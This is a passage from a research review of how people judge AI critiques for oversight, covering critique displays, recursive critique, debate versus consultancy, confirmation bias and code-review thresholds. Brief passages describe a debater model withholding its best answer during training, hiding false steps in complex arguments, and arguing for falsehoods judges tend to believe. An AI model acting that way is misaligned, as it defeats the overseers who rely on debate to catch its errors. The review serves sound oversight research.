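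| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no detectable change) |
| Quotations and reasoning | Higher | Lower, but not clearly |
| Quotations, reasoning and confidence | Higher | Lower, but not clearly |
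| Verdict | Higher | Lower, but not clearly |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Clearly lower |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Clearly lower |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Clearly lower |
| Two opposing outputs | No detectable change | No detectable change |

Quotations without reasoning or a verdict were the only form of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Overall accuracy on the 280 sentences was 67.3% with no help and 73.3% with these quotations. The evidence for this improvement is moderate (*p* = 0.023), and the researchers compared nine forms of help with no help, which made a chance finding more likely.

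People who saw both the reasoning and the verdicts did best when the AI was right and worst when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy of 69.8% implies they were right about 45% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 61.5% for people working alone. This loss nearly cancelled out their gain when the AI was right.

The better display therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If the gains and losses stayed the same on other sentences, reasoning with verdicts would beat quotations whenever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some of the other displays worked better than quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident. But on those sentences, the AI alone was more accurate than the people it was helping, so there was little reason to ask them.

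Showing people the AI's confidence did not protect them from its mistakes. Its confidence on these sentences was always low, and the display showed this. Even so, when the AI's verdict was wrong, people who saw it with a confidence score did clearly worse than people without help. Every assisted group had also read warnings that the information could be misleading.

People in the quotations group never saw the AI's wrong verdict, so their result doesn't show that they got better at weighing the AI's conclusions or resisting bad ones. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may also have been useful even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. The experiment supports giving people the part of a critique that they can check and leaving out the part that they would have to take on trust.

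The published results also don't separate cases where people overweighted a critique by wrongly accepting the AI's "inaccurate" verdict from cases where they missed an error because the AI called the output "accurate". The drop in accuracy could come mostly from one kind of mistake or equally from both.

With two opposing outputs, overall accuracy was 64.9%, which was lower than with quotations and slightly lower than with no help, though the second difference could be due to chance. People had twice as much text to read as in the next-longest display and may have ignored it. The AI also wasn't trained to argue for both sides, so this is a weak test of an approach that other researchers have studied more thoroughly.

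*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar problem with showing people an AI's conclusions on items where it is unsure. On 122 such items, people saw the AI's two most likely answers. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the items the AI got right, with no clear gain on those it got wrong. Developers send uncertain items to people to get an independent judgment, and showing the AI's answers partly defeats that purpose.

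### The benefit disappears with practice

To combine quotations with routing, Jain and colleagues collected more verdicts from people who saw the search results and quotations. A majority vote among these people was right on 84.5% of the 280 uncertain sentences. The AI was right on about 92.3% of the other sentences, so overall accuracy was:

(1,638/1,918) · 92.3% + (280/1,918) · 84.5% ≈ 91%

The exact figure was 91.3%, better than the AI alone (87.7%) and better than routing the uncertain sentences to people without help (89.3%).

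However, many of the people with quotations also had practice, because the researchers had opened this round to everyone who had taken part before, while the 89.3% came from the first round. A later round suggests that practice mattered a great deal. In that round, individuals working without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. On the 280 uncertain ones they were right on 74.1%, almost the same as the 75.1% that individuals had achieved with quotations in the previous round.

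In this later round, quotations no longer made a detectable difference. Routing with unassisted majority votes gave 90.3% accuracy, and adding quotations gave 90.5%. Showing people everything, including the verdict and confidence score, now lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

The likely explanation is that the people improved while the AI stayed the same. Someone who has learned to search well can find the same pages without help, so the quotations add less. People who judge correctly more often also have more correct judgments that a verdict wrong 40% of the time could change for the worse. But the researchers did not assign practice at random, and less able people may have been more likely to drop out between rounds.

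When people could earn a bonus for accuracy, those without help did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1% instead of 61.4%), and quotations no longer produced a clear overall gain. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on it. The extra effort therefore seems to have improved people's own judgment more than their ability to recognize the AI's mistakes.

Every display also made people slower, and search results alone slowed them most. For labelers with enough practice, a developer would be paying for extra time without gaining accuracy. A stronger AI might change this by finding evidence that even skilled people miss, though it would also leave fewer sentences on which people do better than the AI.

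### Is a critique easier to judge than an answer?

Using critics for oversight makes sense only if people can judge a critique more easily than the original answer. There is reason to expect this, because approving an answer means checking that every possible critique of it fails, while rejecting it takes only one valid critique, such as the objection to step 3 of the coat problem.

People could also ask a second critic to examine the first one's critique. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether each extra layer of critique makes judgment easier. They gave 32 graduates in China sets of 64 multiple-choice exam questions. Some people answered a question directly. Others saw two people's answers, critiqued them and chose an answer. Still others saw the two answers and two critiques of them before choosing.

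A critique of critiques uses five pieces of work, counting the two answers and two critiques it builds on. A fair baseline is a vote that uses the same amount of work, either among five separate answers or among three critiques of the same pair of answers.

| Exam | One person's answer | Critique of two answers | Critique of two critiques | Better of the two equal-effort votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
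| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service reasoning | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy and people's confidence both rose at each layer. But the critique of critiques beat the better vote by more than one question out of 64 only in mathematics. For the other exams, combining more people's work explains almost all the improvement. Mathematics may be different because one person can point out a mistaken step and the next can check it, whereas readers of a difficult passage may continue to disagree about what it means.

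The same people then judged AI outputs on harder exams, where the AI did better than they did. Either a small or a large version of the language model Qwen2.5 wrote the answers, the critiques and the critiques of critiques.

| Exam and AI | AI's own answers | Person alone | Person sees AI's answers | Person also sees AI's critiques | Person also sees critiques of those critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
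| Mathematics, small | 46.1% | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, large | 63.3% | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, small | 52.3% | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, large | 65.6% | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answers. Across all four rows, people working alone got 100 of 256 questions right. They got 159 right with the AI's answers, 165 when they also saw its critiques, and 164 with the extra layer. Encouragingly, people who saw two of the AI's answers did better in every row than a single AI answer did. There is only weak evidence that the critiques helped them further, and even weaker evidence that the extra layer did.

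The researchers also removed questions that the AI always got right or always got wrong. On the remaining questions, two AI answers would often differ, so a person would know that at least one was wrong. Real labelers also face questions that a model consistently gets wrong, where comparing its answers would not reveal the error. When the researchers had a medium-sized Qwen model critique two answers that were both wrong, it reached the right answer only 1.1% of the time.

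Other evidence suggests that people don't necessarily find critiques easier to judge than answers. In the summary experiments, labelers agreed with each other about 75% of the time, both on which of two answers was better and on which of two critiques was better. Saunders and colleagues also found that their model was better at telling honest summaries from misleading ones when it directly estimated whether a summary had flaws than when it searched for the most convincing critique and scored that. They also point out that some critiques raise questions as hard as the original one. For example, an objection to a climate plan may depend on a disputed economic forecast.

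A person can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. If a labeler rejects a faulty program because a critic invented a different bug, most studies would count this as a success. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *FindTheFlaws* that researchers have paid too little attention to whether judges identify the real error. They assembled solutions to difficult problems in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, with experts' notes on what is wrong in the faulty ones. Researchers could use such notes to check whether people who rejected an answer had accepted a valid critique or an invented one.

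## Showing evaluators arguments for both answers

A labeler can usually see a model's answer before checking it, and often knows that the model is right most of the time. This knowledge is useful, but it also inclines the labeler to defend the answer. Confirmation bias affects which evidence people look for and remember, and how they weigh it, so a labeler trying to check an answer may instead look for reasons to approve it.

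A labeler can trust a model without being biased. Suppose a model is right on 75% of surgery questions, and a labeler who knows no surgery reads one of its answers. The labeler can sensibly start with 75% confidence that the answer is right, or odds of 3 to 1. If the labeler then finds a textbook passage that would be three times as likely to turn up if the answer were wrong as if it were right, the odds should fall to even. A labeler with confirmation bias explains the passage away and stays at 75%, or never looks for it, and so misses the wrong answers that oversight is meant to catch.

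Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that evaluators may not need to see the model's answer, because they can often guess it. For example, someone checking whether a powerful model is truthful when it claims to share human goals already knows what the model will claim.

One possible remedy is to also show people a case for the other answer. Researchers test this by comparing consultancy with debate. In consultancy, one AI argues for one answer and a person decides whether to believe it. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers, usually over several rounds, and the person decides which is right. In the coat problem, a consultant might argue that the coat costs $100, while in a debate a second AI would argue for $96. Most consultancy experiments make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. In *open* consultancy, the AI argues for the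 answer it would have given anyway, which is closer to how people normally use AI.

### Reading two arguments first

In their first study, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and the own answer of the model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, was right on three of the four. People knew only that it was right most of the time. They put a probability on each answer, discussed the question with the model, then gave their probabilities again. Half of them read two arguments by the model before the discussion, one for each answer. The instructions warned them that at least one argument must contain a problem, and that a flaw in one did not prove the other answer right.

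The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model's answer in log-odds. If *p* is the probability a person gives that answer, then:

change in log-odds = log(*p*<sub>after</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>after</sub>)) − log(*p*<sub>before</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>before</sub>))

People who read both arguments moved by 1.07 in log-odds on average, and people who read neither moved by 1.60. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For someone who starts at 50%, a change of 1.07 leads to 74%, and a change of 1.60 leads to 83%.

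| | Read both arguments | Read neither |
|---|---|---|
| Average move towards the model's answer | 1.07 | 1.60 |
| Final accuracy (model alone: 75%) | 73% | 69% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.376 | 0.329 |

A person who knew nothing about the subject except that the model was right three times in four would raise their confidence in the model's answer from 50% to 75%, a change of 1.10 in log-odds. By that standard, people who read neither argument gave the model's answer too much weight, and those who read both gave it about the right amount on average.

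Yet the arguments did not detectably improve overall accuracy. People were right 55% of the time before the discussion, so talking to the model helped both groups, but neither group was more accurate than the model. Those who read no arguments did clearly worse than they would have by accepting the model's answer every time.

Reading arguments for both answers did make people more accurate on questions the model got wrong, and the researchers found no matching drop in accuracy on questions it got right. This result is exploratory because they had not planned the analysis in advance.

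It is less clear that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Everyone moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, but the arguments did not detectably widen this difference. They may simply have made people more cautious, which helps when the model is wrong but can lead people to reject its answer when it is right. Caution can be enough to change a verdict, since someone who first gives the model's answer a 20% chance will end at 42% after a move of 1.07 and at 55% after a move of 1.60, and so will adopt it only after the larger move.

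The group that read no arguments also had better Brier scores in the table. A Brier score is based on the squared distance between a person's stated probabilities and the truth, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Recchia and colleagues explain that the two groups were about equally accurate, but those without arguments deferred more confidently to the model, which was usually right. The average shift can therefore be close to the ideal even when many individual shifts were too small or went the wrong way.

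Each person faced one question that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. In 20 of these cases, the model had supported the right answer during the discussion. In 40 others, people got it to make contradictory statements, pieced together the answer by asking in different ways, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work on a model whose false claims are consistent with each other.

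### When research makes people surer

Participants in the first study had a median of about seven minutes per question and could not consult outside sources. For their second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. Before researching each question, participants read GPT-4's answer and reasoning. The answers were again right 75% of the time.

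After the research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This also happened in the second wave of participants, who earned a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues conclude that people probably became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it.

This could easily happen with one of their questions, about which of two Lojban sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." Both sentences begin with the same words, and GPT-4 explained that these mean "At the funeral, I". Someone who looks up those words and finds that GPT-4 was right learns nothing about which sentence is better, but may well trust its conclusion more.

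Confirmation bias may not be the only cause. Some questions may have misled both GPT-4 and people searching the web, in which case people would have moved towards the wrong answer even without seeing GPT-4's. To check, the researchers would need a large group who did the same research without GPT-4's answer. They had only ten such people, whose average accuracy was 73%, about the same as everyone else's. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%.

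Half of the 106 people also received six AI-written questions to guide their research. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 74% for the rest. The questions made people move less towards GPT-4's answer when it was right and no less when it was wrong. A good critique should do the reverse. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. One suggestion for the funeral sentence was to check the translation of "At the funeral, I".

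### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who discussed difficult questions with a model did better than either people or the model alone. They suggested that skillful questioning helped, such as asking for specific facts or cross-examining the model about each possible answer.

Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found signs that people may have simply answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. On exam questions that tested factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examining the model had produced the right answers, we might expect people to have sent more messages before right answers than before wrong ones.

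A person who answers the questions they are sure of and accepts the model's answers to the rest can outscore the model without being able to judge its arguments. Suppose the model gets 70 of 100 questions right. The person is sure of 30 answers and right about all of them, while the model gets only 20 of those 30 right. The model gets 50 of the other 70 right, so this strategy scores 80. If a better model also gets all 30 of the person's questions right, the strategy scores no higher than the model alone.

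The message counts are weak evidence for this explanation, because hard questions probably lead to both longer discussions and more mistakes. The pattern also didn't appear in the experiment's reading comprehension questions, where right and wrong answers followed discussions of the same length. The reanalysis still shows that a person and a model together can outperform either one alone even when the person isn't good at evaluating the model.

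### Debates in front of human judges

The first clear success for debate used human debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people judged questions about a story they could not read, while the debaters could quote from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people and 74% after hearing from one human consultant. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. When AIs took these roles, judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after hearing from a consultant. The AIs quoted less useful evidence than people did and were much worse at arguing convincingly for wrong answers.

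When Khan and colleagues (2024) used stronger AI debaters on the same kind of task, human judges reached up to 88% accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). When consultants were stronger, however, judges agreed with them more often and became less accurate. The judges in both experiments lacked the text that contained the answer, so debate may have helped largely by giving them quotations they could not have found themselves.

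Rahman and colleagues tested debate on claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with skeptical ones. Each person judged some claims after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o and others after a consultancy with one copy. There were 448 sessions of each kind. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream views. Among skeptics it was only 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

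Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about scientific developments that few of them knew much about, such as mirror-image biological molecules. Each person judged only one question. Among the 92 people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who had a consultancy instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The debate group started lower by chance, so it had more room to improve. The difference in final accuracy between the two groups is small enough that it could also be due to chance.

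Both experiments recorded people's answers before and after, so we can calculate how often people changed their minds in each direction.

| Experiment | Format | Started wrong, ended right | Started right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues (people with mainstream views) | Debate | 43% | 13% |
| | Consultancy | 42% | 36% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 35% | 11% |
| | Consultancy | 41% | 44% |

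Far fewer people abandoned a right answer under debate than under consultancy, but debate did not correct more mistakes in either experiment. In the COVID-19 experiment, 51% of people who had been right switched when a consultant wrongly contradicted them and nobody argued the other side. People still had some ability to judge the arguments, because 75% of those who had been wrong switched when a consultant *rightly* contradicted them.

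Debate was less successful at overcoming false beliefs about a whole subject. Some of Carro and colleagues' participants, for example, initially believed that nobody had ever built a supersonic aircraft. The debates raised the accuracy of people with such beliefs from 20% to 44%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

### The case for debate and its weak points

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. They argued that if two capable AIs compete to convince a person, the honest one should win, so training AIs to win debates should make them honest. The argument depends on several premises, and critics have challenged each of them.

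In theory, a true answer is easier to defend than a false one, because a liar has to keep a false story consistent while an opponent looks for flaws in it. But *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro and colleagues, 2025) points out that a debater who sincerely believes the wrong answer may argue for it just as well.

An argument's style can also sway judges, whether or not the argument is true. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers slanted the style of the true side in some debates and the false side in others, for example by adding jargon or making the speeches longer. Verdicts moved by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the slanted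 side. The researchers kept only slanted versions that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

People were also right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap is harder to interpret, because the order never changed within a story and there were only four stories. But arguing for the true answer does not seem to have been much of an advantage in these debates, since overall accuracy was not far from 50%.

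Debate relies on the opponent to find the important flaw and point it out, but the opponent may not be good enough to do so. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested AI judges on programming problems and logic puzzles, with a critic that was free to agree or disagree with the proposed answer. Debate beat open consultancy for three of the five pairs of models, the three in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge at this, and debate made no difference.

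An opponent may also hold back. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists this among the unsolved problems with debate. A model in training might withhold its best answer so that training never reinforces it. The safety case in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) depends on the assumption that developers can prevent this.

*The judge can follow the arguments and will check them.* A debater could hide a false step in an argument so complicated that neither the judge nor an honest opponent can find it. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) proposes a version of debate in which one AI breaks its claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The paper supports this method mathematically but doesn't show how human judges would cope with it.

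Judges may also fail to check arguments that are simple enough to follow. In the two pairs of models that did not benefit from debate, Elasky and colleagues found that the AI judge checked much less after a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's objection as evidence in itself. People shown two arguments could do the same, choosing the more confident or fluent speaker. Where debate helped the AI judges, a single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit.

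Irving, writing on LessWrong, identifies systematic human error, where judges' mistakes consistently favor the wrong side, as a weak point for debate. A debater could not plan around random mistakes, but an AI trained to win could learn which false claims people are inclined to believe and argue for those. People who thought supersonic aircraft had never existed would be vulnerable to this. As with a shared critic, adding more judges with the same false belief would not correct the verdict.

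*Debate works better than what people would do otherwise.* The consultancy experiments make this look easier than it is, because their consultants were wrong half the time. The COVID-19 results let us estimate how debate would compare with a better consultant. People were right in 83.9% of the sessions where the consultant argued for the truth and 37.4% of those where it didn't. If people responded the same way to a consultant that was right in a share *q* of sessions, their accuracy would be:

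accuracy = *q* · 83.9% + (1 − *q*) · 37.4%

This reaches debate's 70.1% when *q* is about 70%. A single adviser that is right more often than that could do as well as a debate, with one AI instead of two. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test with human judges and a modern leading model in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

### Better judgment or just more doubt

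Adding an argument for the other side can help people notice a wrong answer, but it can also talk them out of a right one. Let *q* again be the share of answers the model gets right, *g* the accuracy people gain from the second argument when the model is wrong, and *l* the accuracy they lose when it is right. The second argument improves overall accuracy only if:

(1 − *q*) · *g* > *q* · *l*

When a model is right 75% of the time, showing both arguments helps overall only if the gain on wrong answers is more than three times the loss on right ones. At 95%, the gain has to be more than 19 times the loss. A two-sided display that works today could therefore become harmful as models improve, unless people lose almost nothing on right answers.

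Experiments differ on whether seeing arguments for both answers helps evaluators when the model is wrong and hurts them when it is right. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, people did better when the model was wrong and not detectably worse when it was right. Kenton and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison with weak AI judges. These judges did better when the stronger model was wrong but worse when it was right, so debate had no consistent advantage over open consultancy. In Google DeepMind's experiment, opposing fact-checks made no detectable difference in either case.

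A second argument is most likely to improve judgment when people can check the point the two sides disagree on. In the coat problem, for example, the two sides must disagree about step 3, which the labeler can check. Among people who explained their verdicts in the detective debates, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This correlation may not be causal, because some stories may have had both clearer evidence and more obvious culprits.

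A second, opposing argument is also more useful when the first comes from an unreliable adviser. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues, the consultants often argued for falsehoods, and the opposing argument helped people who had started with the right answer keep it. People would also need an opposing argument if an adviser had learned to persuade instead of inform, even if that adviser were right more than half the time.

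But when people cannot check either argument, seeing both can lead them to discount good advice, even though they may feel open-minded. Suppose a labeler reads two fluent arguments about a surgery question, finds both plausible and settles on 50% confidence in each answer. One of the answers came from a model that is right 75% of the time, and nothing the labeler read was a good reason to trust it less. An AI can write a plausible argument for almost any answer on request, so the existence of an opposing argument is hardly evidence.

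## Designing critiques that people weigh by their merits

A better design should make people accept more of the right critiques and fewer of the wrong ones. As before, let *p* be the share of critiques that are right, *a* the share of right critiques that people accept, and *b* the share of wrong ones that they accept. The share of critiques they handle correctly is then:

correct decisions = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·(1 − *b*)

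Raising trust across the board raises both *a* and *b*. If they rise equally, accuracy improves when most critiques are right and falls when most are wrong, but people get no better at telling right critiques from wrong ones. Someone who trusts a critic completely accepts every critique, and someone who distrusts it completely accepts none. In both cases *a* equals *b*, so the decision doesn't depend on whether the critique is right.

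A general warning is meant to lower trust in all of an AI's output, and it may not do even that. In an experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified samples of dark and light cells with help from a simulated AI. On the samples the AI got wrong, people made errors 35% of the time without a warning and 32% with one. People working without the AI made errors on 4% of the same samples.

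To widen the gap between *a* and *b*, a design has to draw people's attention to something that differs between right and wrong critiques, such as evidence they can check. Checking also has to take little effort. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

### When a critic should speak

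A critic can spare people some wrong critiques by not posting them. Suppose it suspects a bug, and *q* is the chance that it is right. A true catch saves *B* minutes of later work, and a false alarm wastes *C* minutes. Posting the comment is worthwhile on average if *q*·*B* is greater than (1 − *q*)·*C*, which rearranges to:

*q* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

With *B* = 60 and *C* = 15, the threshold is 15/75, or 20%. The critic should therefore post some comments that are probably wrong, because one true catch pays for four false alarms. But false alarms can also make readers skip later comments, including good ones. If that raises *C* to 40, the threshold doubles to 40%. Other invented figures show how much the threshold depends on the situation:

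| Situation | *B* (minutes) | *C* (minutes) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 60 | 15 | 20% |
| Ordinary bug, and false alarms make readers skip later comments | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Ordinary bug, but programmers act on only half of the right comments | 30 | 15 | 33% |
| Serious security hole | 600 | 15 | 2% |
| Harmless typo | 1 | 15 | 94% |

A higher threshold means more missed corrections. If a critic suspects ten bugs, each with a 30% chance of being real, it posts all ten at a 20% threshold and catches about three real bugs, but at 40% it posts none and misses them. The rule also requires the critic to judge its own accuracy well. If it estimates a 50% chance of being right on comments that are right only 20% of the time, it will post them at the 40% threshold even though they aren't worth posting.

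### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI trained a code reviewer as part of its GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max models. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a similar calculation for deciding which findings are worth showing:

P(correct) · (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − P(incorrect) · (cost of a false alarm)

Checking has its own term because a programmer has to check every comment, right or wrong. Suppose a false alarm wastes 15 minutes, 10 of them spent checking. A true catch also takes 10 minutes to check, so it saves 50 minutes instead of 60, and the threshold rises from 20% to 23%.

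Trębacz and colleagues chose to let their reviewer miss some bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because programmers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. Users can change this balance with written instructions, asking for only the most critical and certain problems or for as many findings as possible. Better information can reduce both kinds of error. When the reviewer could read the whole codebase and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

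The priorities are reversed for the automated checks used to train code-writing models. These checks should catch as many potential mistakes as possible, and Trębacz and colleagues accept that they will be oversensitive. This fits the threshold formula, since a false alarm in an automated check doesn't take up a programmer's time or make anyone ignore the next comment.

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and more than 80% of the reactions to comments were positive. Zhong and colleagues found a much lower adoption rate for AI suggestions, 16.6%, but they used a stricter measure. They counted a suggestion only if the proposed code largely survived, while OpenAI counts any code change that addresses the comment. None of these figures shows which comments were right,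 and the reactions come only from people who chose to react.

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. On pull requests that Codex had written entirely, 46% of the reviewer's comments led to a change, compared with 53% on human-written ones. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer is still effective on code its own model wrote. But the rates don't account for bugs that the model misses both when writing and when reviewing, because those bugs produce no comments.

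Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk", because teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee. Favoring few false alarms increases this risk, because it makes a critic's flags more trustworthy but its clean reviews less so. In the earlier example, the critic had a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. Of its flags, 67% were right, and 5% of the answers it passed had errors. If a stricter threshold lowers the two rates to 0.5 and 0.02, 86% of its flags will be right, but 11% of the answers it passes will have errors.

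### Judging first

Other designs change how people handle the critiques they see. One has people record their own judgment before the AI gives its view. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of interrupting quick acceptance. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and was wrong for a quarter of the meals. The suggestion appeared immediately in some conditions, while in others people had to choose first, click to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

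| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Choose first, click or wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The interruptions reduced over-reliance but did not remove it. People without the AI still did much better on the meals it got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the interruptions also led to some wrong decisions when the AI was right. Based on a rough calculation from the averages, accuracy on the meals the AI got right was 67% with an interruption and 72% without. The three interruptions did not differ detectably, so the experiment can't show that choosing first was better than a simple pause.

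Later evidence is mixed. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people in Spain judged defendants' guilt from witness testimony and saw an AI assessment before or after making their own judgment. Wrong assessments reduced accuracy more when people saw them first. But *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which three interventions of this type failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

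Agudo and colleagues modeled their task on RisCanvi, a system that Catalan prisons use to assess the risk that inmates will reoffend. Officials see its assessment before confirming or changing it, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. Only 18% of the inmates it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. These figures don't prove that officials over-rely on the system, because it may be more accurate about low-risk inmates. But officials don't record their own judgment before seeing the system's, so there is little evidence of whether they over-rely on it.

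Judging an item before reading the critique helps programmers and peer reviewers less, because they have usually finished their work before a critique arrives. It is more useful for labelers, who might otherwise read the critique before the answer. It may have protected the experts who scored teaching videos before seeing the AI's scores. But it requires people to judge every item fully without help, including the easy ones. They could also become attached to their first verdict and discount a correct critique.

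### Asking for a written reason

In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students in a data science course drafted research proposals and each received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1. Four suggestions were sound, and the rest had deliberate flaws, such as a made-up theory with fictitious references or an irrelevant source of data. All 129 students in the main comparison accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and about half also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

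Students who wrote reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the others. They accepted 86% of the sound ones, compared with 81%, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between acceptance of sound and flawed suggestions was 45 percentage points for students who wrote reasons and 16 for the others, which is some of the clearest evidence that a design can help people tell sound suggestions from flawed ones.

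It's less clear why the requirement worked. Many of the reasons students gave for accepting flawed suggestions were as thin as "worth adding", and one student who accepted made-up evidence wrote "extra evidence always nice". The requirement may have helped partly by making it tedious to accept everything. 31% of students accepted all eight suggestions without it and 16% did with it, though the difference was just short of statistical significance.

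Students had to give reasons for accepting as well as for rejecting, and this may matter. When Beck and colleagues made people type a correction only if they rejected a figure, people accepted more wrong figures. A form that asks for a reason only when a labeler overrules the critic could have the same effect.

Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time spent on the decisions was 297 seconds with reasons and 121 without. That is about three extra minutes per student to stop about one flawed suggestion. If a much better critic made only one flawed suggestion in 20, and the effects stayed the same, stopping each one would take about half an hour of extra work. An organization might therefore ask for reasons only when a mistake would be serious.

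### Letting the AI abstain

A critic with a speaking threshold sometimes stays silent, and people may respond differently if they know it is selective. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. Some received AI advice on every decision, while others saw "No advice available" on two of the first six. The researchers compared how often people in each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where everyone received advice.

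| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall in the less confident group could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' responses was significant. If both changes are real, they roughly cancel out across the whole sample, because the less confident group was three times as large.

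Self-rated experts seem to have grown tired of constant advice. When their first answer was poor, those who always received advice accepted 57% of it early on and 41% later. Among those whose AI sometimes abstained, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. These figures come from only 182 decisions. The experts also reported less mental effort when the AI abstained, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

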